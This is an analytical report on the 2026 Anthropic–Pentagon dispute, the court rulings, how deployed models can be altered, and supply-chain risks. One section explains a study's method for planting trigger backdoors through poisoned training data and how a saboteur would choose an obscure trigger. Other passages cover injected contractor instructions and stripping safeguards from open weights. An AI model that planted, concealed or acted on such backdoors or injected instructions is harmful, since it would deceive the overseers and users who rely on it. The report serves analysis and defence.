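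There is little evidence that the restrictions on Claude had harmed an operation. The Pentagon had used Claude under them for two years, and in that time it gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The District Court found no record of the department identifying a supply-chain risk before March 2026. The offer of exceptions by telephone would have loosened the prohibitions. The danger the Pentagon described was therefore mainly a future one, though that is still a reasonable concern for a military buyer.

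### The case for supplier limits

Anthropic's strongest argument concerns autonomous weapons. It had trained Claude and studied how it fails, and did not believe the model could reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. The Pentagon also tests models, but it knows less than the developer about how they came to behave as they do. Engineers who sell aircraft parts also tell buyers what loads the parts can bear, and few people think this gives them the right to decide air strategy.

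This argument holds only for a time, because models are improving quickly and a judgement about reliability made in January could be wrong by autumn. A contract can account for this by requiring the model to pass a test before a particular use, rather than prohibiting that use permanently.

On surveillance, Anthropic warned that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended", a technical fault that developers can measure. It also argued that surveillance law was not written for AI, and the weak rules on purchased data give that argument some support. But even if the law has fallen behind, that doesn't mean a company should fill the gap. Anthropic's directors are no more accountable to the public than any other company's, and a rival without the same objections could take over the work, whereas a new statute would bind both companies.

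Whether Anthropic's position amounted to a "veto" depends on how easily the Pentagon could switch suppliers. The company did not ask to control other suppliers' models, and it offered to help with the transition. A refusal to sell is an ordinary commercial choice when the buyer has alternatives, and Hegseth said he had many. But if commanders already rely on systems that include the model, replacing it takes months, and until then the supplier's refusal constrains the military much more.

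The Pentagon has the better claim to decide which lawful operations to conduct, while Anthropic has the better claim to know what its model could do safely. These claims conflict less than they appeared to in the public quarrel. A contract could let the government decide on lawful uses and still require evidence that a model is reliable before it selects targets or sorts through Americans' data.

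### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

OpenAI signed its amended contract for classified networks on the day Trump and Hegseth announced Anthropic's exclusion. Altman said in announcing the deal that it included a prohibition on domestic mass surveillance and the principle that humans are responsible for the use of force. He added that the Pentagon already reflected both in law and policy. That may explain why the Pentagon accepted terms from OpenAI that sound like those it had refused from Anthropic. If OpenAI's contract only repeats limits in existing law and policy, it gives the company no veto over lawful operations and does not close any gap in surveillance law.

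In a memo to his staff, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater", according to a news report that the government filed in court. He was a competitor who had just lost the business, and the public can't check his judgement because the government has redacted the relevant parts of the contract.

Even less is public about Google's terms, since its contract for classified networks has not been released. Google has probably accepted an any-lawful-use clause, because Hegseth wanted one in every AI contract and said on 24 February that the department's other vendors would never hold veto power. Depending on the wording, though, a company might accept all lawful uses and still keep, for example, its own monitoring software or the right to stop supplying new versions.

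A heavily redacted version of OpenAI's contract, labelled P00003, includes a request for "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept reported that the expanded version OpenAI and the government agreed to on 6 February had the same label. OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the document looked like an earlier draft by the department. "We rejected that language," he said, and the department agreed to remove it.

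The Justice Department lawyer who had confirmed that the document was the signed version withdrew the confirmation within hours, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI. The lawyer said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, then suggested that there had been "stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released papers and the real contract.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, since negotiators do exchange drafts and offices do send out the wrong file. However, The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing in the release was marked as a draft. The Pentagon could settle this by publishing the relevant clause of the signed version. Either way, Pentagon officials wanted a model that seldom refuses. An any-lawful-use clause removes the supplier's contractual limits, and a model that seldom refuses also lacks most of the limits that training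 could impose. The remaining limits would be the law and the deployer's own restraint. How often military versions of these models actually refuse needs to be measured separately.

### Powers to exclude and compel

A government that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from someone else. The Pentagon went further by using two statutes that Congress wrote to keep dangerous technology out of government systems.

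Congress passed the first, now 10 U.S.C. 3252, in the defence authorisation act for 2011 because it feared that global supply chains had left the Pentagon open to attack. It lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those for intelligence and command, if an "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" them. The Secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available and explain the reasons to congressional committees. The law gives the Secretary no power over other agencies, or over contractors' business unrelated to those systems.

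The second statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" information technology. The head of an agency can bar a supplier from the agency's contracts and subcontracts, again after finding that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The agency must normally give the supplier notice and a chance to respond before acting, but it may do so afterwards if there is an urgent national security need. Only the D.C. Circuit can hear a challenge, and the supplier has 60 days to bring one.

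The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept orders for national defence and fill them ahead of other customers' orders. Hegseth threatened to use the Act but never did, so no court has decided whether it could force a developer to remove a model's restrictions. The regulations normally let a company reject an order if the customer won't meet its established terms of sale, or if the order is for something the company doesn't supply. Anthropic could have argued that both grounds applied to an order for Claude without usage limits. An order to deliver an existing model also would not make the company's researchers build a good successor.

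The District Court saw a contradiction in Hegseth's two threats, because using the Defense Production Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a danger. Both could be true, since a military has more to fear from an unreliable supplier when it depends on that supplier. But Hegseth offered the threats as alternative penalties for refusing the same contract term, which makes them look more like bargaining than an assessment of the risk of sabotage.

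### The courts disagree

Hegseth had relied on both exclusion statutes, so on 9 March Anthropic filed two cases, one in San Francisco and one in the D.C. Circuit. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions on 26 March with a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts while a case continues. Her order still allowed the Pentagon to stop using Claude by lawful means.

On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the other statute. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war. MeriTalk wrote that the two spring rulings kept Claude out of Pentagon contracts but let other agencies use it. Defence contractors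 could also use it outside their Pentagon work.

In her final judgment on 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost everything. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, which violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Her evidence included the language of the two social media posts and the fact that the government had recorded no concern about supply-chain risk before the dispute became public. She also cited Michael's "very close" email, which he sent two days after describing Anthropic as an unacceptable threat.

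She also ruled that the government had denied Anthropic due process by acting before it gave the company notice or a chance to respond. A hearing could have corrected the government's mistaken claim that Anthropic could access its models once they were on Pentagon systems. By the summer, the government had stopped relying on that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with future versions.

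Lin also wrote that Section 3252 covers hidden acts by an adversary, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Hegseth had asserted that no less intrusive measure would work, but he had not shown that anyone had considered one. Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it while he was negotiating the contract. The government admitted that no law authorised Hegseth's order that contractors cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. Lin rejected only Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and its claims against agencies that had taken no final action.

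Within a week, the Pentagon told the D.C. Circuit that the two designations were "distinct agency actions" and that Lin's decision did not help Anthropic overturn the remaining one (MLex, *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation*, 2026).

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao held that section 4713 requires no bad motive. They reasoned that "manipulate" can simply mean to control something skilfully, so the question is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The quotation comes from *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means".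 Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that she had said at the May hearing that she saw no evidence of malice.

The courts disagreed partly because the statutes differ. "Any person" is broader than "adversary", and people can manipulate a system without subverting it. But that can't explain why the courts disagreed about free speech. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, while Lin found that the Pentagon would not have gone so far without the public criticism. Michael's memo supports both findings. He wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and rose again when the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

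Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its rehearing petition of 13 October, argued that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings for the executive. Until the full court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain.

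### Do these powers make supply more secure?

The argument for letting the Pentagon exclude companies from its whole supply chain is that the threat gives them a strong reason to accept its terms. The argument also holds that a supplier that could withdraw during a war is a weak point, and that it is better to find this out during contract talks than during a battle. Two months after the designation, eight companies agreed to work on classified networks.

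The threat probably did not produce those agreements, however. OpenAI had agreed to an expanded contract on 6 February, more than two weeks before Hegseth's ultimatum, and Hegseth said that no other vendor shared Anthropic's objections. Competition for a large customer may have been enough. The government also weakened its own leverage in the San Francisco case, because companies have less reason to give in to a threat if doing so won't remove it. The government argued that Anthropic might secretly alter future models whatever the contract said, and Lin took this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have saved the company.

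There is better evidence of disruption. In a brief that Lin quoted, trade associations for government contractors described "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". Some of their members had to re-engineer products to keep their Pentagon contracts, and nobody had told them what to do about work that Claude had already helped to produce. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted it with concerns. One partner switched to another model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

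In their *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026), which supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, TechNet, CCIA and two other technology groups also predicted that other suppliers would fear similar treatment without findings or due process. These groups want the government to have fewer powers over their members, so their forecasts need checking against what companies do. So far the largest companies have not stayed away, as the eight agreements show. Smaller companies may be more cautious, because a startup would find it harder than Anthropic to survive a designation and pay for two lawsuits, but firms that never bid are hard to count.

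Contractors that stay may also drop suppliers whose position looks uncertain. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider eliminating Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. If they did, the Pentagon's supply chain would depend on fewer developers.

The greater danger may be that suppliers stay but become less candid. The Pentagon relies on developers to report what their models can't do, including in the risk forecasts that its 2025 agreements call for. Anthropic told it that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and the dispute over that warning ended in the company's exclusion. In the San Francisco case, 38 people working in AI argued that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. A rival with similar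 private doubts about its own model now has a reason to describe them vaguely.

The D.C. Circuit's reading of section 4713 strengthens that incentive. If restrictions that a developer openly trains into a model can count as manipulation, most frontier models could qualify, since their developers train them to refuse some requests. The Secretary could then choose which supplier to designate. CCIA argues that this uncertainty will make commercial companies wary of national security work. A company could reduce its exposure by training fewer refusals into its military models, whether or not that made them safer to use.

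The Pentagon could have had most of the leverage without the designation. It could have ended Anthropic's contract, required the next one to allow all lawful uses and given contractors time to adjust. Lin wrote that the department was free to do this and that Anthropic was willing to help. The government replied that ordinary procurement powers would not deal with Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. It may have a point, because the rule Lin cited against this argument exempts off-the-shelf commercial products, and some versions of Claude might qualify. But a contract clause barring defence contractors from using Claude on particular military systems would have closed that gap without requiring the government to call an American supplier a saboteur.

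## Who can reach or alter a model after delivery

In his memo against Anthropic, Michael claimed that the company could disable or alter Claude during an operation. If a supplier could do that, a contract would offer little protection, because commanders might learn of a breach only when the system stopped working.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California examined what Anthropic can do to a model after delivery. The court's account relies mainly on written declarations from two Anthropic executives, who had an interest in the answer. But the Pentagon, which was well placed to contradict them, offered no evidence against them. Its lawyers used one of the declarations to describe how the department tests models.

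### From the developer to a classified network

Anthropic trains each Claude model and hands it to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. The company's part in deployment ends there. Cloud companies and the Pentagon then test the model's security and evaluate its answers before approving it for real work. The testers write prompts that imitate the intended tasks and compare the model's responses with baseline results and people's answers. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests, though it responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests.

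Someone could tamper with a model's weights on the way to the customer. The usual safeguard is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file that changes if any part of the file changes. A matching hash shows that the customer received what the developer sent, but not that the model was safe to begin with.

The model's weights don't change once it is in use, because it doesn't learn from its users. Anthropic can't see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. To update the model, Anthropic has to train a complete replacement rather than send a small update. The Pentagon also tests the replacement and decides when to deploy it.

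The model's training is the only one of commercial Claude's three layers of protection that can still restrain the model after delivery to the government, because its effects are in the weights. The monitoring software on Claude Gov can't intervene, and the usage policy is only a promise. Anthropic therefore influences a delivered model almost entirely through how it trained the model.

A model can fail a commander even if nobody interferes with it. If it was trained to refuse a certain kind of request, it may refuse one during an operation on an isolated network, where Anthropic could not remotely cause or stop the refusal.

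### Shutdown, drift and hidden functions

The Pentagon soon retreated in court from its claim that Anthropic might shut Claude down remotely. On 17 March, Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His second declaration, filed a week later, discussed only the risk from new versions. The government's lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". Anthropic also told the D.C. Circuit in April that it had no "kill switch", as Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026), and Judge Lin found that the government had in effect conceded the point.

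Michael's memo also warned of "drift", in which Claude would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. Static weights rule that out. A model's results can still get worse if the work changes, for instance if an enemy starts using code words that did not exist when Anthropic trained the model. That would be a reason to replace the model, but not evidence of tampering.

The fear of hidden functions is harder to dismiss. A hidden function, or backdoor, is behaviour that a model shows only when it meets a particular trigger, such as a phrase or a date. Nobody can list everything a model will do by inspecting its billions of weights, so a saboteur could hope to leave a backdoor unnoticed. The government's later argument, that Anthropic might tamper with future versions, depends on this possibility.

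Lin answered that the Pentagon tests every version and decides whether to deploy it. The government had offered no evidence that its tests would miss a planted weakness, and did not say that its audit of the Anthropic technology already in use had found anything malicious. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. These are good reasons not to single out Anthropic, although the D.C. Circuit later upheld the company's exclusion under a different statute. But Lin was ruling on the evidence before her, and her ruling does not prove that the tests would catch a planted weakness.

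### Three ways to deliver a model

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a different arrangement for classified work, a "cloud-only" service in which the company runs its own safety software around the model. That software includes classifiers, programs that sort requests or answers as permitted or suspicious, and OpenAI can update them. Engineers with security clearance help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. The agreement does not cover edge devices, such as the computer on board a drone.

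OpenAI wrote that this design lets it check for itself whether the government respects the contract's limits. For example, new terms it announced on 2 March forbid the deliberate tracking of Americans, including with data bought from brokers. OpenAI's classifiers might flag such tracking, which Anthropic could not have seen. However, the public has only OpenAI's description of how the classifiers work.

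The same design gives OpenAI more power over a running system than Anthropic had. A supplier that can update a classifier can block legitimate requests during an operation, on purpose or by mistake. On 27 February, the Pentagon moved to exclude Anthropic over a power to interfere remotely that it turned out not to have. The same day, it signed a contract with OpenAI, which says it has a version of that power. Officials may trust OpenAI more, or think its contract prevents misuse. But an isolated copy gives better protection from remote interference, whatever the supplier's intentions.

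A third option is to use a model whose weights anyone can download. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) distinguishes open-weight models from fully open-source ones, whose developers also release the code and the training data. Users of an open-weight model can run and alter it freely but can't inspect its training data.

| | Isolated copy on a classified network | Supplier-managed cloud service | Downloadable weights |
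|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Claude Gov | OpenAI's classified service | Alibaba's Qwen |
| Who can change the model in use | Whoever holds the weights | The supplier | Whoever runs that copy |
| Who can see the prompts | The deployer and its contractors | The deployer and, at least through its software, the supplier | Whoever runs that copy |
| How to repair a fault | Add a filter locally, or wait for a new model to pass its tests | The supplier updates its safety software or replaces the model | The user alters its own copy or downloads a newer one |
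| If the supplier withdraws | The copy still works but becomes outdated | The service can stop | The copy still works but becomes outdated |

Downloadable weights give a government the best protection against a supplier's change of mind, which may be one reason the Pentagon included developers of open models among its eight companies. But an adversary can download the same weights and spend months looking for prompts that make the model misbehave, without any supplier noticing.

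### What isolation costs

Cutting off the supplier's access to a delivered model stops remote interference by the company and by anyone who has broken into its systems. It also shuts out the people who know the model best. DevX's *Anthropic Says Pentagon-Deployed AI Immutable* describes the drawback as a limit on the vendor's ability to "fix bugs or correct harmful behavior after deployment".

If researchers publish a string of text that makes a model ignore its safety training, the supplier of a managed service can block that string for every customer within hours. On a classified network, the weakness remains until someone inside adds a filter or a corrected model passes its tests. Even if the Pentagon met Hegseth's target of deploying new models within 30 days of release, an attacker could have several weeks to exploit the weakness, plus the time the developer took to train the replacement.

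The supplier also loses the information it needs to fix the model. When commercial Claude refused some of the CDC's prompts, Anthropic could work on the problem with the agency and its partners. An intelligence analyst may not be allowed to show the company a classified prompt that the model refused. The analyst would have to write an unclassified imitation and hope the model refused it for the same reason.

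The Pentagon can recover part of what it loses. Its own staff could read the risk scores that Claude Gov records, which offer no protection unless someone reads them, and could add their own filters. It could also bring in cleared engineers from the developer, who would see the problem on site without a remote connection. But these engineers must be vetted and paid for, and each is another person with access to the system.

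An isolated deployer must also be able to stop the model, since nobody outside can. The Pentagon's principle that AI must be "governable" already requires this. As Pistillo and Stix point out, the principle covers both detecting unintended behaviour and switching the system off, and a model that hides what it is doing would make both harder.

### Poisoned training data

Isolating a model can't remove anything already in its weights. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the public web, where an attacker can plant documents. For years, researchers assumed that poisoning a model required control of a fixed share of its training data, such as 0.1%. Since larger models learn from more text, poisoning them would then require an impractical number of documents.

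Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested that assumption in October 2025. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). They trained half of the models on about 20 tokens, or fragments of words, per parameter, which came to about 260 billion tokens for the largest size. They trained the other half, which were all in the two smaller sizes, on either half or twice as many tokens per parameter.

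The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted to train the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise.

The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. It failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

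Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, using a backdoor closer to what a saboteur might want. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. They repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, without access to the model's weights.

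Prompt-based tests would probably miss such a backdoor. The poisoned Llama models scored about as well as clean ones on standard tests, and they still refused harmful requests when the researchers used a phrase that resembled the trigger, so a tester can't find the trigger by getting close to it. If the trigger were five random words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be 100 billion billion possible sequences, and a tester who tried a billion a second would need more than 3,000 years to try them all.

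The Pentagon tests a model on tasks like those it is meant to perform, so the tests might catch a trigger that is common in those tasks. A careful saboteur would choose a trigger that seldom comes up before a war, such as the name of a minor port near the likely fighting.

The study does not show that 250 web pages could sabotage a current frontier model. The largest model the researchers trained from scratch is small by today's standards, and users would notice gibberish at once. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that make a model safe and helpful. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Training an agent to do something more complicated, such as leak files only in certain circumstances, might take far more examples.

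For a defence ministry, fine-tuning may be the more worrying stage. It comes last, so less training follows that might remove the poison, and the datasets often come from outside contractors whom an adversary could infiltrate. Souly and colleagues caution that nobody has closely studied the practical side of such infiltration. The Pentagon can't inspect everything a developer took from the web, but it can check who wrote each example in its own fine-tuning data and keep a clean copy for comparison.

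### Insiders, stolen weights and contractors

An employee of the developer with the right access could alter the training data directly, rather than plant documents on the web and hope that they end up in it. They could also change the code that rewards the model for good answers. Pistillo and Stix name insiders and people working for foreign states among those who might deliberately make a model misaligned.

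An arrest at OpenAI in October 2026 provided a concrete example of the insider threat. US prosecutors charged an engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room in San Francisco. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), officials believe the engineer wanted to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology. OpenAI staff found the device on about 30 September, plugged into the back of a television and wrapped in toilet paper, and concluded that it had been there for about two days. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) adds that the device's contents were encrypted and that the engineer was not authorised to enter the room.

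These are allegations, and Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). The case is therefore evidence about office security rather than model security. Still, executives' meetings may cover where a company keeps its weights, who can access them and what it is building for the government.

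Anthropic had a different kind of breach that autumn. Researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said their AI agents entered the company's business systems through another firm's software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules for reporting security flaws, which Cathedral denied, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). Anthropic's own account shows that a supplier's security depends partly on companies its government customers may not know about.

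If someone stole the model's weights, the Pentagon's copy would still work but could become less safe to use. The thief could run the model, remove its refusals and use it against the country that paid for it. They could also study it in private for weaknesses. Because deployed weights are static, an attack that works on the stolen copy will work on every identical copy until the deployer adds a defence or replaces the model. Each place that holds the weights, including the developer's offices, cloud data centres and government networks, gives a thief another target.

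Contractors can do harm without changing a model's weights. On a military platform, the contractor's software may add standing instructions to the user's question, select documents for the model to read and decide which tools it can use. An intruder at the contractor could add an instruction to ignore reports from a certain source, and the model would follow it even though the hash of its weights still matched. Integrity checks therefore have to cover the whole system, and testers need to repeat them whenever the contractor changes its software.

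### Chinese models in American products

Some American companies run models from developers that the US government regards as a security threat. In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models in American business. The report's main examples are Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committees described these cases as "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

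American companies use Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. The committees concede that American developers offer no open-weight model that competes on both price and performance. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen to run an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day, and to summarise about 250,000 customer support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so spending records would give little idea of how widely American firms use these models.

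Airbnb runs its copies on servers in the United States, which the committees accept greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. Alibaba has no more access to these copies than Anthropic has to Claude Gov. But a function hidden in the weights would be present wherever the model ran, and the committees warn that ordinary tests may not detect differences in how Chinese models behave.

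The chairmen also worry that models are hard to trace, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without telling customers where it came from. They compare this with telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress eventually set up a $5 billion programme to remove. Engineers can at least locate a radio on a mast, which is easier than finding a renamed model inside a product. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system could take six months, though it said it could switch away from most of the others more easily.

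Nobody can recall a downloadable model once people start to misuse it. The chairmen write that anyone can strip the safeguards from the newest model by Zhipu, a Chinese developer under US trade restrictions, with a few thousand dollars of computing. An American developer reported in September that this model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairmen also cite public reports that an attacker who breached several South Korean banks this autumn used a Chinese tool powered by a DeepSeek model. These dangers would remain even if every American company stopped using Chinese models, because attackers could still download them.

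The chairmen argue that Chinese developers made part of their progress by copying. US investigators found that major developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and reproduce their abilities. This method gives a rival some of the benefit of stealing a model's weights without a break-in. Keeping a military version on a classified network doesn't prevent this copying, since the rival can query the commercial version instead.

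There is reason to read the chairmen's warnings with some care, because the chairmen want Congress to support American open-weight models and their three main examples are not weapons makers. In the Global Times article *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), Chinese industry experts said that the inquiry was political and would raise American companies' costs. The Global Times is a state newspaper with an obvious interest, but the point about cost is fair, since low prices are one of the main reasons companies chose Chinese models.

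The committees' 12 recommendations include a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the AI components in a product (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). A ban would be hard to enforce without such a list, because a contractor may not know which model is behind a tool it bought. The list would also need to cover tools that the contractor uses but doesn't deliver, such as a coding assistant built on a Chinese model. Software written with that assistant may contain no model, but it will still contain code that the model generated.

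## Dependence on one supplier and the cost of switching

The Pentagon took about seven months in 2026 to replace Anthropic's Claude models, which is the best public evidence of how hard it is for a large military to change suppliers. DoorDash gave a similar estimate of six months to replace one embedded Chinese model.

When the dispute began, the Pentagon had agreements with four frontier developers, but Claude was the only frontier model on its classified networks. One reason, according to a defence official cited in Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026), was that Claude was the easiest model to deploy on Amazon Web Services, which provides the largest part of the Pentagon's shared cloud. Fortune (2026) reported that Michael described a "whoa moment" when the Pentagon's leaders realised they were "potentially so dependent on a software provider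 without another alternative". By September he was saying that relying on one model would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because that model might have fallen behind its rivals.

### How the Pentagon removed Claude

Hegseth's announcement of 27 February allowed six months for the change, until 27 August. In a memo dated 6 March, Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, gave the department and its contractors 180 days, which moved the deadline to 2 September. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and only for mission-critical work with "no viable alternative", according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. A second memo, dated 2 April, restarted the 180 days, which moved the deadline to 29 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that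 the two memos were almost identical, except that Davies no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply-chain risk. Judge Lin had blocked that designation a week earlier, which probably explains the omission.

In March, the Pentagon had no replacements ready for Anthropic's models. Early that month, it began testing rival models to see which ones 25 of its "power users" preferred, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. On 17 March, Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving US operations in Iran off Anthropic's products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

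The order also took months to pass down the hierarchy. The Air Force issued its own version, less than a page long, on 21 May. On 9 July, the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them all by 1 September. This was hard to do because software companies often build on each other's products, so a contractor may not know which of its applications depend on Claude.

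Some people delayed the switch from Claude on purpose. A Pentagon technologist quoted in Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) said staff were "slow-rolling" it because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to wait, betting on a settlement before the deadline. No settlement came, and on 25 September the appeals court upheld the exclusion, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

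On 10 September, 195 days after Hegseth's announcement, Michael estimated that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models. He told reporters, including Vincent, that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), an article on the Korean news site iNews24, relayed a BBC report of 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products. The Pentagon appears to have completed the switch some weeks after its first target.

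The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Department of Defense, may be an exception. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that the NSA was using Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in June. A presidential memorandum signed that month allows waivers for pressing needs. The Korean article doesn't mention waivers, so it's unclear from that article whether the NSA also stopped.

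### What the switch cost

The Pentagon has not published a figure for the cost of switching suppliers. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, called it "substantial" but gave no estimate. Palantir, whose Maven contracts could be worth more than $1 billion, had to rebuild parts of its software. Reuters could not determine how long that would take (*Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*, 2026). The contracts that determine who paid for the rebuilding are not public.

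Much of the cost of switching was probably staff time. One official told Reuters in March that staff were now searching some large datasets by hand, with tools such as Microsoft Excel. Programmers lost Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software, and stood to lose the agents they had built to sift through data. A budget would not list the extra work or the lost tools as costs of changing suppliers.

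It is also hard to say whether the replacements work as well. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both. An IT contractor had told Reuters in March that Claude was the best model and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. They could both be right, since a fast model can be inconsistent. Michael was also probably comparing a recent ChatGPT with a version of Claude from before the exclusion. If so, some of the improvement came from six months of general progress.

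A fair comparison would give the old and new models the same tasks and count the errors and the time taken. The Pentagon's test with 25 power users measured their preferences instead. Michael's 90% is also hard to interpret because he did not say whether he was counting systems, users or requests. The last 10% may have been small office tools or the systems that were hardest to change. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that experts urged the Pentagon to publish more about its AI office's work after it renamed the office in November. Publishing the results of this migration would be a useful start.

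The switch went faster than some had feared. Defense One's sources had expected it to take three months to more than a year, and Saunders thought certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. But the president and the defence secretary gave this removal their personal attention. Without that pressure, a unit that wanted to drop a disappointing supplier might wait much longer.

### What staff have to redo

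Suppose a naval intelligence team uses a model to sort reports of ship movements. Replacing the model itself is easy. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes a source close to Palantir as saying it is "simple to swap out the models". Most of the work of switching is in what the team has built around the model.

The team wrote its prompts by trial and error. If the old model applied "confirmed sighting" only to reports with two sources and the new one applies it to reports with one, the same prompt will produce a longer and less reliable list. The team's software is also built for a model that requests map data in a certain format, so a programmer may have to rewrite that connection. In the real case, Defense One's sources expected operators to reconfigure the data they fed into models and to re-examine how they shared data with intelligence agencies, which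 also used Claude.

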